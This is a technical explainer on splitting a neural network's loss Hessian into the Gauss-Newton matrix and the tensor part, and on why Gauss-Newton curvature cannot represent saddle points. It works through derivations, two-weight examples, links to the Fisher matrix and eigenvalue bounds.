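# The Gauss-Newton and Tensor Parts of the Loss Hessian, and Why Gauss-Newton Misses Saddle Points

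## Loss surfaces, curvature and saddle points

A neural network's parameters are the numbers, often millions or billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these parameters to make the loss as small as possible. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on a set of training examples. People often picture the loss as a landscape, where each setting of the parameters is a location and the loss is the height of the ground there. The first derivatives of the loss give the slope, and the second derivatives give the curvature, which is whether the ground bends up or down along a given direction.

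The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, is the exact sum of two parts. The first, the Gauss-Newton matrix, comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, and for the usual losses it has no negative curvature. The second comes from the curvature of the network itself and can have positive or negative curvature. Many training methods, and much of the theory, keep only the Gauss-Newton matrix. A quadratic approximation of the loss that uses only this matrix has no saddle points, although real loss surfaces do.

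### Parameters, outputs and loss

Write θ for the list of all p parameters, fᵢ(θ) for the network's output on training example i, and tᵢ for the target, the output that example should have. An output can be one number or several; an image classifier with 1,000 categories produces 1,000 scores. A function ℓ gives the loss on one example, and training minimises the average over n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(fᵢ(θ), tᵢ)

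Most of what follows uses one of two choices of ℓ. Squared error is ½‖fᵢ − tᵢ‖². Cross-entropy, the standard choice for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right category. Both are convex in the output, which roughly means that they are bowl-shaped, so a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Error whitening* that the loss is almost always convex in the output but is not convex in the parameters θ, because θ affects the loss through the network.

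The gradient g lists the slope of L with respect to each of the p parameters. The output gradient is the derivative of ℓ with respect to the network's output on one example; for squared error it equals the prediction error r = fᵢ − tᵢ. The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, so a small move v in the parameters changes the outputs by about Jv. The null space of J is the set of moves that leave every training output unchanged to first order (Jv = 0). By the chain rule, the gradient is the average, over examples, of the transposed Jacobian times the output gradient.

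Grosse calculates in *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of course notes, that the Jacobian of a modern image classifier has billions of entries for a single example. The Hessian of a network with p parameters has p² entries, or a trillion for a million parameters. Programs therefore almost never store either matrix in full. Instead, they compute its product with a chosen vector, which takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network.

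### Why Hessian eigenvalues are curvatures

The Hessian H has in row i and column j the second derivative of L with respect to parameters i and j. It appears in the second-order Taylor expansion, the many-variable version of the one from school:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

A vertical slice through the loss surface at θ, taken along a unit vector v, shows the loss as a function of the distance s moved from θ in that direction. The second derivative of this function at s = 0 is vᵀHv. The slice bends upward there if vᵀHv is positive and downward if it is negative, in which case v is called a direction of negative curvature.

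The curvature along every slice can be computed from p of them. Because H is symmetric, it has p mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, directions v in which Hv = λv for some real number λ, the eigenvalue. Along a unit eigenvector, the curvature vᵀHv equals λ. Along any other unit direction, the curvature is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. So no slice has lower curvature than the one along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and a direction of negative curvature exists exactly when H has a negative eigenvalue.

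A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if it has no negative eigenvalues, positive definite if all its eigenvalues are positive, and indefinite if it has both positive and negative eigenvalues. A positive semidefinite matrix can have zero eigenvalues. This matters for neural networks because they usually have more parameters than they need, so the loss barely changes in many directions.

### Minima, saddles and plateaus

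A critical point is a point where the gradient of the loss is zero. It can be a local minimum (no nearby point has lower loss), a local maximum (no nearby point has higher loss), or a saddle point (some nearby points have higher loss and others have lower loss).

The function 5x² − y² of two parameters x and y has zero slope in both directions at the origin, where its Hessian has eigenvalues 10 and −2. The surface curves upward along x and downward along y, so the origin is a saddle point. Along the diagonal between the axes, the curvature is the average of the two eigenvalues, 4, so checking only that direction would miss the descent along y. The origin is also a strict saddle, which *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) defines as a critical point whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. As *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict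 saddle points* (2019) notes, this definition includes local maxima whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Including them is harmless for most purposes, because the negative eigenvalue gives a descent direction there too.

The function x³ − 3xy² also has a critical point at the origin, but every second derivative there is zero. Three valleys descend from the origin, separated by three ridges. The surface is called a monkey saddle because it has dips for two legs and a tail. The descent is cubic, so it starts slowly. At a distance of 0.1 from the origin, a valley floor has dropped by only 0.001, whereas −y² has dropped by 0.01. The origin is a degenerate saddle, meaning that its downward directions show only in derivatives higher than the second. At distance d from the origin, the Hessian's eigenvalues are +6d and −6d, so negative curvature is present everywhere except at the critical point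 itself.

*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) uses both surfaces as test cases, but it calls any critical point "degenerate" if its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. By that standard nearly every saddle of a large network would be degenerate, including those with a direction of negative curvature. This section uses the narrower sense, which covers only saddles without such a direction and which *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (2024) calls "non-strict".

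The eigenvalues at a critical point settle some cases and leave others open:

| Function | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | The origin is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x² + y² | 2, 2 | a minimum |
| 5x² − y² | 10, −2 | a strict saddle |
| x² + y⁴ | 2, 0 | a minimum |
| x² − y³ | 2, 0 | a degenerate saddle |
| x³ − 3xy² | 0, 0 | a degenerate saddle |
| −x⁴ − y⁴ | 0, 0 | a maximum |

A negative eigenvalue of the Hessian rules out a minimum. If no eigenvalue is negative but at least one is zero, the Hessian alone doesn't determine whether a critical point is a minimum. For example, x² + y⁴ and x² − y³ have the same Hessian at the origin, but only the first has a minimum there.

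A plateau is a region that is almost flat in some direction. Dauphin and colleagues describe it as having Hessian eigenvalues close to, but not exactly, zero. They also count regions where some eigenvalues are so much larger than others that the directions with small eigenvalues look flat by comparison. Plateaus often surround saddles, and an optimiser crossing a plateau can appear to have converged when it has not.

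Dauphin and colleagues argue that critical points at high loss are almost all saddles, rather than the bad local minima that textbooks warn about. Their argument rests on results about random functions of many variables. At a critical point high above the global minimum, each eigenvalue of the Hessian is about as likely to be negative as positive, so getting all positive eigenvalues is like tossing thousands of heads in a row. A neural network's loss is not a random function, so the argument is only suggestive until somebody measures real networks.

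### What an optimiser does with a curvature matrix

The gradient gives the direction of steepest descent but not how far to go. Second-order optimisers get a distance by building a simple model of the nearby landscape and stepping to its lowest point. In the notation of Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, with B for the curvature matrix, the model is

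M(δ) = L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀBδ

If B is positive definite, M has a single minimum. Setting M's derivative g + Bδ to zero gives the step δ = −B⁻¹g.

Different methods amount to different choices of B. Plain gradient descent uses the same curvature in every direction, B = (1/α)I, where I is the identity matrix and α the step size. Newton's method uses the true Hessian, so that Newton's step is

δ = −H⁻¹g

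Along each eigenvector, this step is minus the slope divided by the curvature, so for a given slope, the step is shorter where the loss curves more sharply.

Newton's method is much faster than gradient descent in a narrow valley such as 50x² + ½y², whose curvatures are 100 and 1. At each step, gradient descent multiplies each coordinate by 1 − αh, where h is the curvature along that coordinate. It converges along x only if α is below 0.02, and then y shrinks by less than 2% a step, so halving it takes more than 34 steps. Newton's method reaches the bottom in one step. Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, attributes much of the difficulty of training deep networks to such valleys, because a method moving slowly along the valley floor appears to have found a local minimum.

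Newton's method runs into trouble when H has a negative eigenvalue. Take a direction v with curvature −c, where c is positive. Along it the model reads

M(sv) = L(θ) + s·gᵀv − ½cs²

This is a parabola that opens downward. Whatever the slope gᵀv, the last term dominates once s is large, so M falls without limit and has no minimum to step to. If H has an inverse, the formula −H⁻¹g still gives a step, but it leads to the point where the model is level, which along v is the top of the parabola. This is why Newton's method can be attracted to saddles. Squared error and cross-entropy cannot go below zero, so the real loss must stop bending downward somewhere, but the quadratic model does not show where.

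One remedy is damping, which adds a positive multiple λ of the identity to the curvature matrix before inverting it. If λ is larger than the size of the most negative eigenvalue, every curvature in the model becomes positive, so the model has a minimum again. Damping also shortens the step in every direction that already curved upward. Saddle-free Newton, which Dauphin and colleagues propose, instead replaces each eigenvalue of H by its absolute value. The most common remedy replaces H with a matrix that cannot have negative eigenvalues, usually the Gauss-Newton matrix, sometimes with a little damping to remove its zero eigenvalues. Slides from a University of Toronto course on training neural networks explain that if the replacement matrix C is positive definite, the step −C⁻¹g starts out downhill wherever the gradient g is not zero, because the step's product with the gradient, −gᵀC⁻¹g,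 is negative.

### Where Gauss-Newton comes from

Carl Friedrich Gauss published the Gauss-Newton method in 1809, in a book on the orbits of celestial bodies. It addresses nonlinear least squares, the problem of choosing the constants in a formula to minimize the sum of squared errors against a set of observations when the formula is not linear in those constants. The method replaces the formula with its linear approximation at the current guess, solves the easier linear problem, and repeats from the new guess. It needs only first derivatives. Schraudolph (2002), in *Fast Curvature Matrix-Vector Products for Second-Order Gradient Descent*, extended the idea from squared error to general convex losses and showed how to multiply the resulting matrix by a vector in time proportional to the number of parameters. Martens brought the method into deep learning in 2010, using products of this kind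 to train deep autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it).

Martens could have used the true Hessian there, since products with it are also practical to compute. The Gauss-Newton matrix needed about half the memory, ran nearly twice as fast, and removed the problem of negative curvature. It also gave better search directions on every problem Martens tried, even where there was no negative curvature, which suggests that being positive semidefinite is not the method's only advantage. Martens also cites an opposing view from Mizutani and Dreyfus, who had argued in 2008 that training should look for negative curvature and exploit it. The method is still used on modern architectures. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, applied it in full to language models of up to 150 million parameters.

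For a convex loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot represent a saddle. This does not imply that training with it gets stuck at saddles. To compute a step, the optimiser multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix, and the gradient comes from the true loss. Slightly off the ridge of 5x² − y², the loss already slopes down away from the saddle in the y direction, and the gradient includes this slope whatever curvature matrix the optimiser uses.

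### Names for the two parts

We write the loss Hessian as H = G + S, where G is the Gauss-Newton part, also known as the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), and S is the tensor part, which Gauss-Newton methods discard. The tensor part is named for the second derivatives of the network's outputs, which form a three-index array, or tensor, with one p-by-p matrix for each output.

S has no standard name. Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues call it "the residual" in *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (2014), although they subtract the Fisher information matrix from the Hessian instead of G. The two matrices are closely related and are equal for many common losses. The name "functional Hessian" goes back to Singh and colleagues' *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021), which studies both parts. *Neglected Hessian component explains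 mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) uses "Nonlinear Modeling Error", or NME, to avoid confusion with the full Hessian. *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) calls S the "non-convex contribution", and *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) calls it the "curvature-residual term".

"Residual" is the name most likely to mislead, because in least squares the residual is the prediction error r, the difference between a prediction and its target. For squared error, r is one of the quantities used to compute S.

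## Deriving the two parts of the Hessian

The split H = G + S is exact and follows from the product and chain rules. It holds for any network and loss at every point where both have second derivatives.

### Squared error

With one parameter, one training example and one output, the loss is L = ½r², where r = f(θ) − t. Its first derivative is L′ = r·f′. Both factors depend on θ, so the second derivative has two terms:

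L″ = (f′)² + r·f″

The first term is a square, so it cannot be negative. The second term is negative when the output is too low and f bends upward, or when the output is too high and f bends downward.

With p parameters and n examples, the same two steps give each entry of the Hessian:

∂²L/∂θⱼ∂θₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ (∂fᵢ/∂θⱼ)(∂fᵢ/∂θₖ) + (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ ∂²fᵢ/∂θⱼ∂θₖ

If J has one row per example, the first sum is the (j, k) entry of JᵀJ, so in matrix form

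H = (1/n) JᵀJ + (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ ∇²fᵢ

where ∇²fᵢ is the p-by-p matrix of second derivatives of the network's output on example i. The targets are constants, so ∇²fᵢ is also the matrix of second derivatives of the prediction error rᵢ. The first term is G and the second is S.

### Any loss

For a general loss, take one example and write z₁, …, zₘ for the m numbers that the network outputs. Write cₖ = ∂ℓ/∂zₖ for the components of the output gradient. The gradient of the loss on this example has the entries

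∂ℓ/∂θⱼ = Σₖ cₖ ∂zₖ/∂θⱼ

A small change in the parameters affects this sum in two ways. It changes the outputs, and with them the output gradient c. It also changes the derivatives ∂zₖ/∂θⱼ, unless the network is linear in its parameters. The first effect gives G and the second gives S. Averaged over examples,

G = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ

S = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ cᵢₖ ∇²zᵢₖ

Jᵢ is the Jacobian for example i, and Aᵢ is the output Hessian, the m-by-m matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs. For squared error, Aᵢ is the identity and cᵢ is the prediction error, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

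For a single example, the tensor of the outputs' second derivatives has size m × p × p. We reduce it to a p × p matrix by multiplying each output's matrix by the matching component of the output gradient and adding the results, an operation called contraction. We can also get S by holding the numbers cᵢₖ fixed at their current values and taking the Hessian of the weighted sum of outputs (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ cᵢₖzᵢₖ(θ) with respect to θ.

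S is zero if the network is linear in its parameters, as in linear regression, or if the output gradient is zero on every example. Grosse points out that the second condition is stricter than θ being optimal. A network too small to fit its training set has nonzero output gradients even at the global minimum, so G generally differs from the Hessian there. With cross-entropy, the output gradient can become very small but never exactly zero, because the network never assigns a probability of exactly 1.

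*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) chooses a loss for which S is zero at the starting point. The targets are the outputs of an already trained network, so every prediction error at that point is zero and the Hessian equals G. Its flat directions are then the eigenvectors of G with eigenvalues near zero, and there are no negative eigenvalues to complicate the search.

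### Why G has no negative eigenvalues

For any direction v in parameter space,

vᵀGv = (1/n) Σᵢ (Jᵢv)ᵀAᵢ(Jᵢv)

The vector Jᵢv is the first-order change in the outputs on example i. If the loss is convex in the outputs, Aᵢ is positive semidefinite, so every term of the sum is at least zero. Therefore vᵀGv ≥ 0 for every v, and G is positive semidefinite. The proof assumes nothing about the network except that it has first derivatives, so it holds for any architecture and any parameter values.

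For squared error, vᵀGv is the average of ‖Jᵢv‖², which is zero exactly when v is in the null space of J. For cross-entropy, the output Hessian with respect to a classifier's scores is A = diag(q) − qqᵀ, where q₁, …, qₘ are the probabilities computed from those scores. Then uᵀAu is the variance of a random variable that takes the value uₖ with probability qₖ. This variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all the uₖ are equal. Such a u adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

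Convexity is essential to the proof, and some losses in common use lack it. One counterexample is a network that predicts the variance of a Gaussian distribution as well as its mean. Let the outputs be the mean μ and the variance V, and let the loss be minus the log-probability of the target t, leaving out a constant:

ℓ = ½ log V + (t − μ)²/(2V)

The output Hessian has diagonal entries 1/V and (t − μ)²/V³ − 1/(2V²), and off-diagonal entry (t − μ)/V². Its determinant is −1/(2V³). Since the determinant is the product of the two eigenvalues, one of them is negative for every target and prediction. For example, when V = 1 and μ = t, the eigenvalues are 1 and −½. G can therefore have negative eigenvalues too. Having the network output μ/V and 1/V instead fixes this, because the same loss is convex in those quantities.

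### A network with two weights

The smallest network with a saddle has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by both. With input 1 and target 1, the output is f = ab and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Its ingredients are

r = ab − 1, J = (b, a), ∇²f = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

where the inner brackets are rows. The two parts of the Hessian are therefore

G = [[b², ab], [ab, a²]]

S = [[0, ab − 1], [ab − 1, 0]]

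G has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0, and S has eigenvalues r and −r. At (0.5, 0.5) the output is 0.25, so r = −0.75, and the matrices are

G = [[0.25, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]]

S = [[0, −0.75], [−0.75, 0]]

H = [[0.25, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.25]]

All three matrices have the same eigenvectors at points where a = b. One is the direction (1, 1), in which both weights grow together, and the other is (1, −1), in which one grows as the other shrinks. The eigenvalues of G and S therefore simply add up:

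| Point (a, b) | Direction | Eigenvalue of G | Eigenvalue of S | Eigenvalue of H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The origin is a strict saddle because the gradient r·(b, a) is zero there and the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. Changing one weight has no effect on the output while the other is zero, so G is the zero matrix at the origin and all the curvature, upward and downward, comes from S.

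At (0.5, 0.5), the curvature of G along (1, 1) has the wrong sign, at 0.5 instead of the true −0.25. Along (1, −1), G has zero curvature, while the true curvature is 0.75. So G isn't an upper bound on the Hessian, because S can add positive curvature as well as negative. At (1, 1), the network fits its target, so S is zero and G equals the Hessian.

### G as the Hessian of a linearised network

G is also the exact Hessian of a different loss, which keeps the loss function ℓ but replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current parameters θ. A step δ from θ then gives the outputs fᵢ(θ) + Jᵢδ. The linearised network has no second derivatives, so S is zero for this loss. At δ = 0, the linearised network has the same outputs and Jacobian as the real one, so the new loss has Hessian G and the same gradient g as the original loss.

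For squared error, the loss of the linearised network is

(1/2n) Σᵢ ‖rᵢ + Jᵢδ‖² = L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀGδ

The right-hand side is the quadratic model that a Gauss-Newton optimiser minimises. It is an average of squares, so unlike the model built from the true Hessian, it can't fall below zero. Martens cites a related 2011 result by Chen. For squared error on one example with one output, G is the only matrix whose quadratic model is never negative and is zero on a subspace of dimension p − 1. The true loss is also never negative, and the parameter settings that fit the example generally form a surface of that dimension. So G reproduces some of the loss's large-scale shape even where it gets the local curvature wrong.

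For cross-entropy, the loss of the linearised network is convex but not quadratic, and G is its Hessian only at δ = 0. Abreu and colleagues implement two optimisers based on this loss. Their Gauss-Newton method minimises its quadratic approximation. GN-prox-linear minimises the full loss of the linearised network, which keeps the loss function's higher derivatives but still discards the network's curvature.

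A convex function of a linear function is convex, and a convex function has a global minimum wherever its gradient is zero. So at every critical point of the real loss, including saddles and maxima, the linearised loss has a global minimum. In the two-weight network at the origin, the linearised output is 0 for every choice of weights, so the linearised loss is ½ everywhere.

*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* notes that G contains second derivatives of the loss function but only first derivatives of the network, and that S is the only part of the Hessian containing the network's second derivatives. How much this matters depends on how well the linear approximation holds. Martens cites results showing that sufficiently wide networks, under certain assumptions about their initialisation, stay close to their linearisation throughout training. Martens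 suggests that modelling the curvature in S may be pointless for such networks.

### Inside the tensor part

The network's second derivatives come from two places, the bends in its activation functions and the multiplication of weights in different layers. An activation function φ turns the input s of a unit into its output, or activation, φ(s). Martens writes S as a sum that keeps the two sources apart. If each activation function acts on one unit at a time, the contribution of one training example is

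C + Cᵀ + Σ (∂ℓ/∂φ(s)) · φ″(s) · (∇s)(∇s)ᵀ

The sum runs over all units, and ∇s is the gradient of the unit's input with respect to all the parameters. Each unit adds curvature along a single direction, ∇s. The curvature is positive if φ″(s) and the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output have the same sign, and negative if their signs differ. For example, tanh bends upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones, so a unit's contribution can change sign when its input crosses zero.

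Martens suspects that these signs change often and unpredictably during training, as units move between the convex and concave regions of their activation functions and predictions move from one side of the target to the other. If so, the curvature in G is safer to rely on for a long step. Martens also argues that a small sample of the training data gives a better estimate of G than of H, because contributions from different examples can cancel in S but not in G, where each is positive semidefinite. Martens bases both points on the formula rather than on measurements.

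The matrix C comes from the interaction between layers. When a weight multiplies an earlier unit's activation and feeds the result into a later unit, changing both the weight and the activation changes their product by the two separate effects plus an extra term. For this weight and a parameter θⱼ in an earlier layer, the entry of C is the derivative of the loss with respect to the later unit's input, times the derivative of the earlier activation with respect to θⱼ. In the two-weight network, the entry for b and a is r × 1, and this interaction accounts for all of S. That network has no activation function, so S can be nonzero and cause a saddle even in a linear network.

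An earlier version of Martens's paper left out C and concluded that H and G are equal wherever H exists in networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, which outputs the larger of its input and zero. The final version includes C and concludes that in these networks H and G agree only on their diagonal blocks, which contain the entries for pairs of parameters in the same layer. *Neglected Hessian component* likewise attributes the same-layer entries of S entirely to φ″, which is zero for ReLU everywhere except at its kink.

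*Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) derives S for a ReLU network with two weight matrices, A followed by B. If the parameters move in the direction (ΔA, ΔB) without switching any unit on or off, the second derivative of the output on an input x is 2ΔB·D·ΔA·x, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for the others. This derivative is zero if only one matrix changes. Reversing ΔA alone flips its sign, so for every direction in which S has positive curvature, there is another with equally negative curvature. Along any direction of length 1, the curvature from S is at most the average of ‖r‖·‖x‖, so it shrinks as the errors do.

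With a smooth activation function σ, both sources appear side by side. *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* gives the second derivatives for a network with one hidden layer, where each neuron has incoming weights w, a bias and an output weight c. The output is a sum over neurons, so parameters of different neurons have no joint second derivative, and S consists of one separate block per neuron. Leaving out the bias and a scaling factor, the block for one example is the prediction error times

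[[0, σ′xᵀ], [σ′x, cσ″xxᵀ]]

The entries with σ′ pair the output weight with the incoming weights, so they belong to C + Cᵀ. The entry with σ″ comes from the activation function's curvature. G, by contrast, links all the neurons, but its rank is at most the number of training examples (times the number of outputs, if there are several). The Hessian of such a network is therefore the sum of a block-diagonal matrix and a matrix of limited rank.

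For networks with branches and skip connections, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, describe the network as a directed graph whose nodes compute vectors. They start with second derivatives with respect to the activations, not the parameters. For a node that computes σ(Wx + b), the second derivative of its i-th output with respect to inputs j and k is

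σ″(sᵢ) · Wᵢⱼ · Wᵢₖ

where sᵢ is the i-th entry of Wx + b. The local source term weights this by the loss gradient at output i and sums over i. The activation version of S is zero at the network's output. Moving backward through the graph, each node receives the S of the nodes it feeds, transformed by the Jacobians of the connections, plus their local source terms. Curvature that arises in one layer thus spreads to all the layers before it.

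In the graph form, if every node is piecewise linear in its inputs, all the local source terms are zero away from the kinks, and so is the activation version of S. Using ReLU doesn't guarantee this, because attention layers multiply activations by one another and normalisation layers divide by them. Even where the activation version is zero, the parameter version usually isn't, because the product Wx has a nonzero mixed second derivative in W and x. In the archival version of their paper, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh withdraw their original claims to novelty, credit the split to earlier work, including Schraudolph's, and trace exact Hessians of neural networks back to Bishop in 1992.

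### Where the network ends and the loss begins

The Hessian H depends only on θ and L, but the split also depends on which part of the computation counts as the network and which as the loss. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) describes the two extremes for a least-squares problem. If the network ends at its prediction, G is the classical Gauss-Newton matrix. If the network just outputs its parameters and the loss includes everything else, G is the full Hessian. The proof that G is positive semidefinite then no longer applies, because the loss isn't convex in θ.

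In classification, the softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, can be treated as part of the network or part of the loss. Grosse treats it as part of the loss, as do Abreu and colleagues. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, and it is also convex in the probabilities because −log q is a convex function of the probability q. G is therefore positive semidefinite under both conventions, but the two versions of G can differ greatly.

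Consider a classifier with two categories whose only parameter, θ, is the score, so that the correct category has probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The second derivative of the loss, −log q, with respect to θ is q(1 − q). If the softmax is treated as part of the loss, the network is linear, so S = 0 and G = q(1 − q). If the softmax is treated as part of the network, G = (1 − q)². When the classifier is badly wrong, with q = 0.1, the true curvature is 0.09, but putting the softmax in the network gives G = 0.81 and S = −0.72. An undamped step computed with this G is one ninth as long as the Newton step.

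According to Martens, Schraudolph advises moving as much of the computation as possible into the loss while keeping the loss convex. Deriving G linearises the network but not the loss, so anything in the loss keeps its exact curvature. Under any split with a convex loss, all of H's negative curvature comes from S. The choice of split affects how large S is and how much positive curvature G contributes to offset it.

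### The link to the Fisher information matrix

Many losses are minus the log-probability that the network assigns to the correct label. For these losses, statisticians use another curvature matrix, the Fisher information matrix F. Its definition uses the training inputs but replaces each training label with one drawn from the network's predicted probabilities for that input. If g is the gradient of the loss on one input with its new label, then F is the expected value of ggᵀ, averaged over the inputs.

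By the chain rule, g = Jᵢᵀc, where c is the output gradient, so F has the same form as G but with the expected value of ccᵀ in place of Aᵢ. By a standard identity, this expected value equals the output Hessian Aᵢ averaged over the drawn labels. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) explains that F and G are therefore identical if Aᵢ doesn't depend on the label. This is true for squared error, where Aᵢ is the identity, and for cross-entropy on the scores, where Aᵢ is diag(q) − qqᵀ.

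The Gaussian with a predicted variance fails this condition because its output Hessian contains the target t. Averaging the output Hessian over targets drawn from the network's own prediction gives a diagonal matrix with entries 1/V and 1/(2V²). Both are positive, so F is positive semidefinite even though G may not be. This is true of F in general, because it is an average of matrices of the form ggᵀ.

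F is also the expected Hessian of the loss when labels are drawn from the network. *Neglected Hessian component* shows that the terms with the network's second derivatives average to zero, so G does not contain them. Under squared error, a drawn label is the network's output plus noise with mean zero, so the expected output gradient is zero. Under cross-entropy, the output gradient is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the drawn category and 0 elsewhere, and its expected value is also zero. Since S is linear in the output gradient, its expected value is zero too, which leaves only G.

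S can therefore be small without a perfect fit. If the labels occur with the probabilities the network predicts, individual output gradients can be large, but their contributions to S mostly cancel over a big training set. S is large when the errors are systematic, as they are early in training.

F is sometimes confused with the "empirical Fisher", which uses the real labels instead of labels drawn from the model's predictions. When the softmax is counted as part of the network, G for cross-entropy is exactly the empirical Fisher. In the one-parameter classifier, for example, the gradient is −(1 − q) and G is its square, (1 − q)². Martens gives a simple case in which using the empirical Fisher produces bad optimisation steps. For the loss ½θ², with a single example whose input and target are both zero, the true curvature and F are both 1, but the empirical Fisher is θ². The resulting step,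 −θ/θ² = −1/θ, grows in size as θ approaches the minimum at zero.

### Multiplying by H, G and S

Software can compute the products Hv, Gv and Sv without forming any of the three matrices. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters θ move in the direction v. A program can therefore compute it by differentiating the gradient function along v, which Grosse does in one line of code.

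The product Gv takes three steps, which follow the formula JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ from right to left:

1. A forward pass through the linearised network computes Jᵢv, the first-order change in the outputs on each example.
2. The program multiplies this change by the output Hessian Aᵢ. For squared error this step does nothing. For cross-entropy, diag(q) − qqᵀ times a vector u is q times u, entry by entry, minus q multiplied by the single number qᵀu.
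3. A backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients, multiplies the result by Jᵢᵀ.

The program then averages over examples. Abreu and colleagues also avoid forming G when they compute a full Gauss-Newton step for a language model. They linearise the model, take the quadratic approximation of its loss, and run another optimiser, Muon, on that approximation.

Subtraction gives the third product, Sv = Hv − Gv, if Hv and Gv use the same examples and the same boundary between network and loss. In the two-weight network at (0.5, 0.5), take v = (1, 1). The change in the output is Jv = 1, and multiplying by Jᵀ gives Gv = (0.5, 0.5). The gradient r·(b, a) changes along v at the rate Hv = (−0.25, −0.25). Therefore Sv = (−0.75, −0.75), which is −0.75 times v and agrees with the table of eigenvalues. A program can also compute Sv directly by holding the output gradients fixed, using them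 as weights in a sum of the outputs, and taking the Hessian-vector product of that sum.

For ReLU networks, these programs miss the effect of the kinks, where a small change in the parameters switches a unit on or off and the slope of the loss can jump. Grosse notes that the software library JAX returns zero for the second derivative of ReLU, even at the kink, where that derivative doesn't exist. The computed S therefore includes the interactions between layers but not these jumps.

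## What algebra proves about negative curvature

When the loss is convex in the network's output, all negative curvature comes from S. This limits where negative curvature can occur and how strong it can be, for any architecture and any data, wherever the second derivatives exist.

### Limits on the eigenvalues

For any direction v,

vᵀHv = vᵀGv + vᵀSv

The first term on the right is never negative, so the loss bends downward along v exactly when vᵀSv is below −vᵀGv. S must therefore be negative enough along v to outweigh G. For example, in the two-weight network with output ab and target 1, at points where a = b, G contributes 2a² along (1, 1) and S contributes a² − 1, so the curvature is 3a² − 1. S is negative along this direction for every a between 0 and 1, but the loss bends downward only when a is below about 0.58.

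If v is a unit vector, vᵀHv is at least vᵀSv, which is at least the smallest eigenvalue of S. So the smallest eigenvalue of H is never below that of S. There is a limit on the other side too. If u is the unit eigenvector of S with the smallest eigenvalue, the curvature of H along u is λmin(S) + uᵀGu, and H's smallest eigenvalue can't exceed it. Together,

λmin(S) ≤ λmin(H) ≤ λmin(S) + uᵀGu

The two ends meet when G has no curvature along u. This always happens if u is in the null space of J.

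More generally, let v be any direction in the null space of J. Then vᵀGv = 0, so the true curvature along v is vᵀSv. If vᵀSv is negative, v is a direction of negative curvature along which G has zero curvature. The gradient has no component along v either, because gᵀv is an average of terms that each contain Jᵢv, which is zero. For example, at (1.5, 1.5) the two-weight network's output is 2.25, which is too high. Moving to (1.5 + s, 1.5 − s) changes the output to 2.25 − s². There is no first-order change, so G has zero curvature in this direction, but the loss falls because the output gets closer to its target. The eigenvalue of H along (1, −1) is −1.25. Saddles that arise from duplicated neurons also have such directions.

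As *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* shows, each hidden ReLU unit supplies one null-space direction. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. At c = 1, this rescaling moves the parameters in the direction t = (w_in, b, −w_out), so Jt = 0. The loss is constant along the rescaling curve, but the curve bends away from the straight line along t. Differentiating the constant loss twice with respect to c gives

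tᵀHt = −2 w_outᵀg_out

where g_out is the gradient with respect to the outgoing weights. So whenever shrinking a unit's outgoing weights would lower the loss, the loss also bends downward along t, and G misses it. At a critical point g_out is zero and so is this curvature, which means that rescaling gives negative curvature on slopes but never at a saddle.

### How many negative eigenvalues

Write neg(H) for the number of negative eigenvalues of H, and neg(S) for that of S. Then

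neg(S) − rank(G) ≤ neg(H) ≤ neg(S)

The upper limit follows from Weyl's inequality, which implies that if we list the eigenvalues of H and S in increasing order, each eigenvalue of H is at least as large as the matching eigenvalue of S.

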